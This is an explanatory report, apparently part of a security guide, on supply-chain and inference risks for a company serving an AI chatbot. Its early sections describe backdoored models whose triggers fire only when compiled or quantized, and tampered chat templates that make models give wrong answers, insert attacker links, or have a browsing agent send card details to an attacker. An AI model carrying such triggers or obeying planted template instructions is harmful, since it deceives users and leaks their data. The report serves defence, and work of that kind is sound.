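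Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular Hugging Face models that nobody had tampered with, and in 31 of them found patterns that made the compiled model disagree with the original. This is weaker evidence of danger because they started with images adjusted until the model's top two answers were almost tied, and the resulting patterns were large.

Language models have the same weakness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, altered seven open models so that a trigger word had an effect only when the model ran in a faster mode, for example after being compiled or having its numbers rounded to 8 bits. On tasks with two possible answers, the attack's average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4% depending on the mode. The attack also worked in vLLM in many cases, though results varied across models. The strongest of the three defences they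 tried cut the success rate to at most 2%.

Someone who tests a downloaded model in its ordinary mode and then serves it in a faster one has not tested what customers will use. Testing it with a different compiler from the live server's may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues made one trigger that worked 99.8% of the time with a single combination of compiler and chip, and no better than chance with five others. The test machine therefore has to match the live server's compiler, compiler settings and type of chip.

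### Tampered chat templates

Anyone who can upload a model can tamper with its template. GGUF files store the weights as plain data, but they also carry the chat template. Companies that release models often don't publish small versions, so other people make the GGUF files and upload them. Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

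Researchers added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen models. If a user's message contained a certain phrase, such as "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions then fell from 90% to 15%. When asked what Tesla's father had wanted him to become, for example, one model said a doctor instead of a priest. Without the phrase, the altered template produced the same text as the original, so a test that didn't use the phrase could not detect the change.

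With a different instruction, models inserted a web address chosen by the attacker in more than 80% of answers on average. The effect was similar in four inference engines, including vLLM and SGLang, because each ran the template before passing the text to the model. In a test shop, a web-browsing agent with a tampered template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the payment page, then completed the purchase normally.

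Hugging Face's security scans found nothing wrong with the tampered files. The scans check for malware and unsafe file formats, but a template contains only ordinary text and simple commands. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, got similar results, with success rates of up to 100% but much lower ones on some tasks and weaker models. They also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to review 40 tampered templates five times each. It flagged a problem in only 15 of the 200 reviews, and it never flagged a clean template. Newer models would probably do better, but an AI review that finds nothing shouldn't replace comparing the template with the original.

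### Comparing with a second implementation

Differential testing also works for inference servers. The shop could send the same questions to vLLM and to the transformers library at temperature zero and examine every case where the answers differ. Developers used this method in about half of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied.

Some differences are harmless rounding, because two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit. EKKA, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, separates these from faults with a ratio:

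error ratio = (distance from the server's result to the precise result) ÷ (distance from the reference's result to the precise result)

The precise result comes from running the reference program in 32 bits. The server and the reference are then run in the lower precision normally used, and the ratio is the server's deviation from the precise result divided by the reference's. If the reference is off by 0.02 and the server by 0.03, the ratio is 1.5 and rounding could explain it. If the server is off by 0.6, the ratio is 30 and something is probably broken. The tool uses AI agents to match the parts of the two programs, then computes the ratio for each part and looks for the first place where it jumps and stays high. Its first guess was right for 80% of the errors in the test set, at a cost of about $30 each, and it also found four new errors that the developers confirmed.

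Two programs can give the same wrong answer if they share a faulty component. For example, vLLM and transformers would both use a tampered template if they loaded it from the same download. A comparison can reveal tampering only if one program uses the template, tokenizer and weights from the original publisher.

### Keeping reference scores

Comparing a model's token scores is more sensitive than comparing its output text, because a fault can change the scores a great deal without changing which token ranks first. The team records the scores for a fixed set of prompts on a version it trusts, then checks after every change that the new scores are within a set tolerance of them. *MemVanta* (2026), a proposal for running models on ordinary processors, recommends this check. It lists a mismatched tokenizer, a mistake in how the program tracks word positions or rescales numbers, and faulty quantization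 as possible causes of a large gap. For a fixed input, *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) records the largest difference from the reference, whether a second run gives the same result, and a hash of the output.

Stored scores might not have revealed the XLA fault, which occurred when the program chose among tokens after computing their scores. To detect that kind of fault, a test has to check the chosen tokens as well. *DiFR* (2025) does this by giving a trusted program the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, and checking whether it would have chosen the same tokens. The method detected sampling errors and deliberately inserted bugs, and it distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A company that rents a model could use the method to check that it is getting the version it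 pays for, as long as the provider discloses the seed and the company can run the same model itself.

### How many test prompts are enough

If a fault affects a fraction p of answers, the chance that n random prompts produce at least one affected answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If it affects 1 answer in 1,000, then 10,000 random prompts would produce about ten affected answers on average, and the chance that they produce none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

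On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the model gets about 90% right, random token choices can move the score by up to about 0.3 percentage points between runs. If a component spoils ten answers, the score falls by only 0.1 points, too little to notice in the total. To find the spoiled answers, the team has to compare each answer with that of a trusted version.

The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use. The XLA fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so sending 10,000 prompts one at a time might never have triggered it, even if it affected many customers. The shop should remove personal details from recorded questions, then replay them at the rate customers send them.

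Random prompts, like fuzzing, will almost never hit a trigger that an attacker has made rare enough. If one input in a billion sets it off, 10,000 random prompts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting it off. A 95% chance would take about 3 billion prompts, or nearly a year of testing at 100 answers a second. The image trigger in *ImpNet* contains 300 bits of random information, so no practical amount of random testing would find it.

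Attackers who want ordinary users to set off the trigger have to choose a more common one, which is easier to find. If 1 customer in 10,000 writes "please answer precisely", a test with 10,000 real questions has a 63% chance of including the phrase. The test would expose a tampered template only if the team compared the answers with those from the publisher's template.

### Reading templates, rebuilding small models and pinning versions

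For rare triggers, inspecting the component works better than testing its output. A chat template is plain text, usually a few hundred lines at most, so a reviewer can extract it from the model file and compare it with the one in the publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. Any added condition that checks for particular words in a user's message needs an explanation. Companies often change templates for good reasons, such as to add safety rules, so the comparison will also flag harmless edits. A team can keep its own approved template in its code repository, review changes to it like any other code and have the server load that copy. Fogel and colleagues also suggest scanning for suspicious patterns, but an attacker who expects the scan can disguise the condition.

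Nobody can read a model's weights as they would read code, but a team can check a quantized model by rebuilding it, as it would a package. It repeats the quantization on the publisher's original with the same settings and compares hashes. This too requires reproducible builds. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that without them, an attacker can hide changes to between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights in one common 4-bit format. Checking only a sample of the weights takes less work but can miss small changes. If an attacker altered 10 of a million blocks of weights, checking 1% of the blocks would have about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. A 95% chance would require checking about 26% of the blocks, or 95% of them if the attacker altered only one.

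The team should also pin exact versions of everything that affects the numbers: PyTorch, the CUDA libraries, the compiler, the inference server and the tokenizer library, along with their settings and the model's revision. Otherwise a routine reinstallation could change the answers without anyone knowing which component caused it. Anyone who changes one of these should rerun the comparisons before customers use the new version. Pinning would not have prevented the XLA fault, because the compiler already contained the mistake and a change to Anthropic's own sampling code exposed it. The team therefore also needs to rerun the comparisons when it changes its own code.

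## Taking updates and limiting what a component can do

Pinning keeps a system as it was when the team tested it, including flaws that nobody had found yet. To repair one, the team has to install a newer release. Updating at once risks installing planted code before anyone notices it, but waiting leaves the system open to flaws that attackers already know about.

Waiting for an update was risky in October 2026, when kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in Linux's network code that could let a stranger take over some servers without logging in. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the fix came out in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat were still preparing their own updates on 31 October. Attackers could study the public fix in the meantime. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the kind of connection the attack used,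 and saw scanning that seemed intended to find them. Administrators who had no update yet could turn off the network feature involved and restart the services that used it. A temporary restriction like this often makes it safer to wait for an update.

### Pins, lock files and mirrors

Suppose the shop adds LiteLLM so that its chatbot can switch to a rented model when its own server is busy. If the dependency file lists only `litellm`, each new installation fetches the newest release. With an exact pin, `litellm==1.82.6`, every installation fetches that version.

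Pinning only the packages a project names itself does little to limit automatic updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates for 20,000 JavaScript projects, first with the projects' own version rules and then with every direct dependency pinned. The average project had 432 dependency links that allowed automatic updates under its own rules, and 428 with the pins. In projects with 498 or more dependencies, pinning increased the number of these links. npm, unlike pip, can install several versions of a package side by side, so a pin that conflicts with another package's rule can bring in a second copy with unpinned dependencies. Pinned projects also had more dependencies with known vulnerabilities, 2.7 on average instead of 2.1, though the simulation assumed that nobody updated a pin by hand all year.

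A lock file avoids the first problem because it also fixes the version and hash of each transitive dependency. `pip freeze` lists versions without hashes, and its output is not a lock file, according to PyPI. A library's lock file doesn't apply to projects that use the library, so the shop needs its own. Regenerating it may bring in newer versions, so a person should review the changes.

Scripts for AI agents can bypass the project's lock file. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep that used a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. One script named a dependency without a version, so the installer fetched the current release whenever the script ran. An attacker could publish a malicious release after the skill was reviewed, without changing the skill's own files, so a reviewer would have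 found nothing wrong.

A private mirror is a company's own store of packages, which its machines use instead of the public registry. It lets the company decide which releases come in, but somebody has to make that decision. In *your upstream is not your friend*, Cloudsmith, which sells package storage, describes how packages enter a store unchecked and everyone then assumes they are safe. A mirror that takes in packages this way could keep supplying a malicious release after PyPI had removed it.

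### Dependency cooldowns

A dependency cooldown is a rule against installing new releases until they have been public for a set time. In pip 26.1 or later, the line `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` in the `[install]` section of the configuration file sets a three-day wait. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks through packages and found that eight lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites chalk, debug and other npm packages that attackers altered in September 2025. Developers download these packages more than 2 billion times a week, but the malicious versions were available for only about two hours.

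GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update. Shorter waits offer less protection. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, but in October 2026 a tampered Claude Code extension stayed available in Cursor, a related editor, for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that up to 5,000 people may have received it.

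Cooldowns need an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, skip the wait when an update repairs a known vulnerability, and a pip user can set the wait to zero for one installation. The automatic exception works only if the tool can identify the release as a security fix. OSV listed the redis-py flaw late, so a tool that relied on OSV would have treated the first repair as an ordinary update until the listing appeared. A release that skips the wait has also had less scrutiny, so someone should compare it with the previous version before it reaches customers.

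Teams can also get the settings wrong. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026, before Dependabot made one the default. Most chose seven days. One further project had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so its cooldown didn't delay any updates. A cooldown set in one project's files doesn't protect a developer who runs `pip install litellm` somewhere else, so PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine. A company could also enforce it at its package mirror and block direct access to the public registry.

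Cooldowns don't stop attacks that stay hidden longer than the wait, as the XZ backdoor did. They also don't catch ordinary flaws, which can sit in a package long after any cooldown ends, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. A group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project and used it on 19 March to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, which runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, at malicious code. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* gives these figures. A project that had pinned the action to one of those tags would still have run the malicious code, but pinning it to the hash of a clean commit would have prevented this.

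LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy at all. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of LiteLLM's build shared one environment, which also held the project's publishing credentials. They believe that the tampered scanner read those credentials and that the attackers then used them to publish releases.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions had malicious code in the file for LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests to different models. Version 1.82.8 also included `litellm_init.pth`. Python can run code from `.pth` files whenever it starts, so this version could attack a machine even if no program there used LiteLLM. The code collected SSH keys, cloud and database passwords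 and other secrets, then sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain LiteLLM did not own.

PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and quarantined the LiteLLM releases 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM reported that they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI served the downloads and quarantined the releases itself.

People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI used this number to estimate that 40% to 50% of installations had no pin. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,490 to 1,980 a minute, which would give roughly 226,000 to 302,000 over 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 53% of the lower total and 39% of the higher one. PyPI used a middle rate of about 1,700 a minute, which gives 46%.

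This estimate is rough because downloads aren't spread evenly over the week, and the attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours. If the normal rate at that time was higher than average, the unpinned share was lower than estimated. The number of downloads also doesn't equal the number of victims, because one build server can install the same package many times a day.

This is how each safeguard would have affected a team that used LiteLLM.

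| Safeguard | Effect on 24 March | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pin on LiteLLM | Keeps the older, clean version | Doesn't help teams that don't know another package installs LiteLLM |
| Lock file with hashes | Fixes LiteLLM even as a transitive dependency | Someone may regenerate the file during the attack |
| Private mirror | Keeps the release out if new versions need approval | A mirror that copies on request passes it on |
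| Three-day cooldown | Skips both versions, which PyPI removed the same day | An installation that ignores the setting |

LangWatch, a software company that uses LiteLLM in its product, reports in *a note on the litellm vulnerability* that its lock files kept the malicious release out. LiteLLM's official Docker image was also safe because it pinned its dependencies. Checking for a provenance attestation would probably have helped less, because LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for publishing without long-lived tokens only after the attack.

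The theft seems to have led to further attacks. Three days later the same group published malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for voice services. Researchers at Endor Labs suspect that the group found Telnyx's publishing token on a machine with the malicious LiteLLM installed, according to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026). LiteLLM has since separated its build steps, but attackers compromised its releases again in October, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

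### Do cooldowns depend on other people's losses?

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that teams with a cooldown use everyone else as unpaid testers. Other people install the bad release, suffer the theft and raise the alarm, and the cautious team then avoids that release. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to discover the attack.

Woodruff replied in a Lobsters forum discussion of the essay that security companies do most of the early work because they earn money by finding malware quickly. Their scanners examine new releases without waiting for a victim. Woodruff wrote that scanning companies found the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, and that although the attacks had victims, the discoveries did not depend on them.

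The reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise, but scanners miss some attacks. Datadog notes that its scanner, GuardDog, detects malicious packages only if it has rules for the signs an attacker leaves. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it was already running on a test machine. Somebody has to install a release before an attack like that is found, and a longer cooldown passes more of the risk to those who don't wait.

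The essay instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry would hold each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examined it, before anyone could install it. Debian similarly makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who had never heard of cooldowns, and it could alert maintainers to a release they had not made. But the registry would need staff to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue, and attackers would try to get their releases classed as urgent. Until registries offer such a queue, a cooldown is still worth having, and a company can rely less on others by scanning releases during the wait.

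### Separating the parts of a server

Pins and cooldowns reduce the chance of installing a bad release, but some bad releases will still get through, and so will ordinary flaws. The next step is to limit what any component can do once it is running.

Removing unneeded features is a good start. The tampered Claude Code extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for SSH login, but the key worked only if the machine was running an SSH service. Removing openssh-server from NVIDIA's image would have little downside once someone has checked that nothing uses it. Removing features doesn't protect against flaws in the ones that remain.

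Running components in separate processes keeps a fault in one from exposing everything. The shop could run LiteLLM, the inference server and the refund tool as different users in different containers, each with its own files and Python packages. A malicious `.pth` file in LiteLLM's container would then not run in the inference server. The components still have to exchange messages, which should use a data-only format such as msgpack to avoid a flaw like ShadowMQ.

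Running components in separate processes takes a lot of GPU memory if each process needs its own copy of the model. A model with 20 billion 16-bit weights takes up 40 GB, so two copies take 80 GB. A team can save memory by sharing one inference server and isolating the parts around it that handle files, web requests and tools. Text messages between these parts are tiny, but a team that decodes video in a separate process has to move far more data.

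### Sandboxes on GPU servers

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses a program can use. Its strength depends on what enforces the restrictions. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that grades restrictions from 0 to 4. A restriction that a program can ignore, such as an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) for sending traffic through a filter, gets a 1. A restriction that the kernel enforces and the program cannot undo gets a 3. Planted code may be written to ignore grade 1 restrictions, so a vetter should give them no credit.

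Containers on the same machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let planted code escape its container. These flaws have become cheaper to find. Hackaday reports that in one run in October 2026, OpenAI's automated system produced 948 working exploits that turned limited access to a desktop version of Linux into full control, at about $1,279 each. Some of these exploits may not work inside a container, which blocks access to parts of the kernel. A virtual machine isolates code more strongly because it has its own kernel.

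GPUs make both options harder to use. A container that uses an NVIDIA GPU has to communicate with the driver in the host's kernel, so the sandbox must allow that access, and a flaw in the driver could let code escape. A virtual machine can run its own driver, but it normally needs a whole GPU or a fixed share of one, which would make it harder for a shop with several small models to share unused GPU capacity among them. Code that doesn't need a GPU, such as an image decoder or a refund tool, can run in a strict sandbox without these problems.

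### Least privilege and outbound connections

Least privilege means giving each process only the permissions its work requires. The inference server needs to read the model's weights, use the GPU and answer requests from the shop's own server. It doesn't need the customer database or permission to start other containers. If the malicious Telnyx package found a Kubernetes token, it tried to start a container with full privileges on every machine in the cluster. That step would have failed if the token had lacked permission to create containers.

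Least privilege takes time, because someone has to work out what each program needs and revise the list after updates. It also can't remove permissions that a component needs for its job. LiteLLM's proxy has to hold keys for the AI services it calls, so planted code inside it can read those keys. The shop could limit the damage by giving LiteLLM a separate key for each service, each with a low spending limit.

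Blocking outbound connections can keep stolen secrets from leaving. Most of the shop's servers need to contact only a few known addresses, so the firewall can allow those and refuse the rest. This rule would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from reaching `models.litellm.cloud`, whereas a list of known bad addresses would probably not have included a domain set up for the attack. It would also have blocked the connection that the tampered Claude Code extension opened to its operator so that the operator could connect back through it.

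Blocking outbound traffic is awkward for AI servers that download models when they start. The team can instead download and check the weights in advance and load them from its own storage, which also fixes the revision. Build machines are harder to restrict because they often need services that attackers can use too. In the May 2026 attack on TanStack and other packages, the malware sent stolen data through the network of a messaging service that companies rarely block. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that it could also upload the data to GitHub using stolen tokens. A firewall that allows all of GitHub would have let that through. Blocking outbound traffic also doesn't stop a backdoor like the one in XZ, which the attacker used by connecting to the machine.

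### Tensorlake and the machine that installs the library

Developers install Tensorlake's npm library to run AI agents and AI-written code in isolated environments that the company sells. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack*, published on 8 October 2026, identified version 0.5.144 of the library as malicious.

The release contained a preinstall script, which npm runs before it installs a package. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that the script ran on the developer's laptop or build server. It looked for GitHub and npm tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and settings for AI tools, and it could use stolen publishing rights to spread to the victim's packages. The script ran even if the developer never started an agent or loaded the library. Tensorlake's sandbox was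 not at fault, because it isolates the code that customers run inside it, and the script ran outside it before the library was installed.

Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication. The library has about 12,000 downloads a week, or 1.2 a minute on average, so about 13 downloads would have happened before detection, and more may have followed before npm removed the release. A three-day cooldown would have prevented all of them.

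Turning off install scripts would also have stopped this attack. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* notes that npm is changing to run a dependency's install scripts only if the user allows them. Some packages use these scripts to compile code or fetch files for a particular machine, so a team has to approve exceptions. The change does not cover code that runs when a program loads the package, and it would not have stopped LiteLLM's `.pth` file.

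Installing packages is safer on a temporary machine that holds no valuable secrets and can reach only the company's mirror. That machine can build the shop's container image from the lock file. A separate step, which runs none of the installed code, then signs and publishes the image with credentials that expire after a few minutes. The server receives the shop's live passwords only when it starts. The build takes longer, particularly if every temporary machine has to fetch PyTorch and CUDA packages again. Saving those files in a shared cache speeds up the build but brings back the risk of a poisoned cache, as happened at TanStack.

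Even with this arrangement, a malicious package can enter the finished image and stay inactive until the live server starts. The restrictions on that server's permissions and connections then determine what the package can steal.

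## Responding to a bad component and who is answerable

After a malicious package runs, the team has to find out what it reached and repair the damage. Suppose the shop starts its LiteLLM container from the image tagged `latest` at noon UTC on 21 October 2026. Attackers had pointed that tag at a malicious build of version 1.107.0 14 minutes earlier, so their code now runs alongside the shop's keys for rented AI models.

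### Why removing the package is not enough

By the time a user uninstalls LiteLLM, the malware has probably sent the user's keys to its operators. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* pointed out about the March attack that a copied key keeps working until its owner revokes it. In October, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the release to see which AI models the accounts could reach, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Criminals use such accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense.

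The malware also left behind a `.pth` file and a background program, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). The file, like the one in the March release, started the credential thief whenever Python started, and the program checked a GitHub page every hour for new code to run. Uninstalling with pip was risky because pip is itself a Python program, so running it would restart the malware. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project told users to delete the files from the command line first, then stop the background program, and preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2.

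### The order of work

The team first has to establish where and when the component ran. SBOMs and lock files show which systems include LiteLLM, and installation logs show which of them fetched it while the bad version was available. PyPI served that version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, but Docker Hub's images stayed up until 14:20. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that a deployment file that says `latest` doesn't show which image started. The team therefore has to compare the hash of the image that ran with the hashes LiteLLM published. The search should include laptops and temporary build machines, some of which now exist only in logs. The absence of malicious files doesn't clear a machine that installed the release, since the malware or a later cleanup may have removed them.

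Next the team disconnects the affected machines and copies their disks and, if possible, their memory. It should also export logs from GitHub, the cloud provider and the firewall to a place the attacker can't reach. In the October attack, someone used a stolen LiteLLM account to delete the records of the malicious build, which left investigators with fewer logs, as Help Net Security reported. Disconnecting the server takes the chatbot offline, so the shop should decide in advance who may order that.

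Responders normally isolate an affected machine before revoking its keys, and this order was especially important in the TanStack attack of May 2026. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes a background program that checked GitHub about once a minute to see whether the stolen token still worked, and erased the user's home directory if it didn't. A responder who revoked the token first could have lost the evidence along with the user's files. But leaving a powerful token active for hours is also dangerous. If nobody can get to the machine quickly and its files are backed up, revoking the token immediately is probably better.

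The team then uses a clean machine to replace every credential the component could have read, even if no one has seen the malware look for it. Creating a new key often leaves the old one working, so someone has to disable the old key and then try it to confirm that the service rejects it.

| Credential | How to make the stolen copy useless | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Key for a rented AI model | Delete it at the provider | Usage and bills since the theft |
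| Database password | Change it and close open sessions | Unusual queries and exports |
| GitHub token | Revoke it, and any keys created with it | New commits, build runs and accounts |
| Cloud access key | Delete it and end temporary sessions started with it | New users, roles and keys |
| Certificate for signing apps | Have the platform refuse new apps signed with it, then revoke it | What the certificate has signed |

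Even large companies can fail to replace every stolen secret. Aqua Security, which makes the Trivy scanner, discovered a break-in in early March 2026 but did not replace all of its secrets. The attackers kept their access and used it to tamper with Trivy, which led to LiteLLM's first compromise. Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026) also reports that a large US technology company told the researcher Kevin Beaumont in August that it had long since replaced its stolen secrets. Beaumont checked and found that nearly all of them still worked.

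Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes one such mistake in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The TanStack malware ran on its build machines on 11 May, and staff replaced the credentials they thought it had exposed but missed one belonging to an automated GitHub account. Sixty hours after the malware ran, an intruder used that account to change code, and later copied all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay. After confirming the intrusion, it suspended all its GitHub applications, including those with no known link to the attack, and took about 30 hours to finish replacing the credentials that might have leaked. Grafana Labs says neither its own investigation nor an outside firm's found altered code in its products.

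After replacing the credentials, the team looks for other ways the attacker could get back in, such as new accounts, added SSH keys, startup files and changes to build scripts. Cleaning an infected machine piece by piece is unreliable because the malware could download more code at any time, so the team should rebuild the machine from a trusted image and a checked lock file. It should restore customer data separately, without copying over old program files.

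Notification can start as soon as the team knows who might be affected. The shop may have to tell customers, the companies whose keys it held, regulators and the component's maintainers. It shouldn't wait for an outside warning. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that researchers didn't link files from the March theft to 2,488 corporate domains until August, and that many other files contained nothing to identify their owners.

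Accidental faults need a shorter version of this procedure. When LiteLLM 1.100.0 ran one customer's system out of memory in September 2026, the fix was to return to an earlier version or install the repaired one. Some accidental faults also expose credentials. In March, LiteLLM found that one of its features could copy users' API keys into logs. No attacker was involved, but an affected team would still need to find out who could read the logs, delete the copies and replace the keys.

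### OpenAI and the malicious Axios release

On 31 March 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job for signing the company's macOS apps downloaded and ran that version.

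The job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate, which macOS uses to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. It also had access to the material for notarization, Apple's check of an app before its developer distributes it. The certificate covered ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. A thief could have used it to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine.

OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. That was sensible, because an investigation can rarely prove that nobody copied a file, and updating an app is far less trouble for users than a convincing fake would be.

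OpenAI announced the replacement on 10 April but delayed full revocation of the old certificate until 8 May to give users time to update. Revocation makes macOS block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with that certificate. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarization under the old certificate, so that macOS would block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed everything notarized with the old certificate, found nothing unexpected, and confirmed that nobody had altered its published apps.

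The cause was a badly configured job. It referred to outside code by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it had no cooldown for new packages.

### OpenAI and TanStack

OpenAI began introducing such controls across the company after the Axios incident, but had not finished when attackers published the malicious TanStack packages on 11 May. Two employees' devices lacked the new settings and installed the malware. According to InfoQ (2026), the code ran during installation, and outside researchers detected it within about 20 minutes. Even a one-day cooldown on new releases would therefore have protected both devices.

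OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some of the internal code repositories that two employees could open. The attackers took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI isolated the devices and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted code releases, and reviewed user and credential activity. It found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen material or reached customer data.

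The repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on iOS, macOS, Windows and Android, so the company replaced those too. Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June, the second required update in two months. Malware on an ordinary laptop may be able to reach certificates kept in a repository. A separate signing service is safer because it can sign an approved app without giving the key to the person or program requesting the signature.

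Both accounts are OpenAI's own, although the company hired outside investigators each time. They also show why a team needs a list of the machines that haven't yet received a new safeguard. The team could restrict those machines to installing packages from the lock file until their settings are up to date.

### LiteLLM's unrevoked key

LiteLLM's developers replaced their PyPI, GitHub and Docker keys after the March attack, as Dholakia and Jaff described at the time. The October attack began with a different key, the master key to the company's internal platform for running AI agents. On 27 May someone at the company published it in a configuration file in a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file from the repository's history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub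 Tokens* (2026) gives the company's timeline of what followed.

On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token with full permissions that belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, although the agents needed it only to propose code changes. The attacker used that access to steal the tokens of two more engineers.

On 21 October the attacker turned off the protection on the main code and pointed the release process at `Berri-AI/litellm`, a copy of the real project, `BerriAI/litellm`. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to one device in the company's office, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, and the attacker had the tokens to act as both. LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malware,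 so a signature check would have passed.

An outside researcher reported the release 27 minutes after it appeared, and PyPI quarantined it 77 minutes after the report. By then, according to the security company Wiz, people and automated systems had downloaded it about 49,000 times. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw to enter another internal server and had found the tokens in its logs. Two days later it traced the attack to the master key instead. If the company had patched the server and closed the investigation, the key could have gone on working. Its early containment was broad enough to allow for this mistake, because it had removed all but one unaffected user from its GitHub organisation and cut the links that let the organisation publish to the registries.

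LiteLLM also replaced the key it used to sign container images, and in November it stopped storing a signing key. Not storing the key makes it harder to steal, but would not by itself have stopped the October release. A much simpler step was missing in May. Every exposed key needs a named person to revoke it, a deadline, and a test that the old key no longer works.

### Who answers for what

A company that installs LiteLLM or vLLM usually has no contract with the people who wrote it. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, supply the code "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law allows. Several parties still have work that only they can do.

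| Party | What it can do | Position under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainer | Repair the code and protect the accounts that publish it | Outside the Cyber Resilience Act if the project isn't commercial |
| Package registry | Withdraw a bad release for everyone | Hosting a package does not by itself make the registry its seller |
| Firm that adopts the code in a product | Choose, check and update components | Answers for the product, including its open-source parts |
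| Firm that deploys the AI system | Disconnect it and tell customers | Answers for the personal data it handles |

The shop adopts the code and deploys the system, so it has both firms' duties. If it bought the chatbot from a supplier, the contract should state how soon the supplier must report a bad component and who pays for the investigation.

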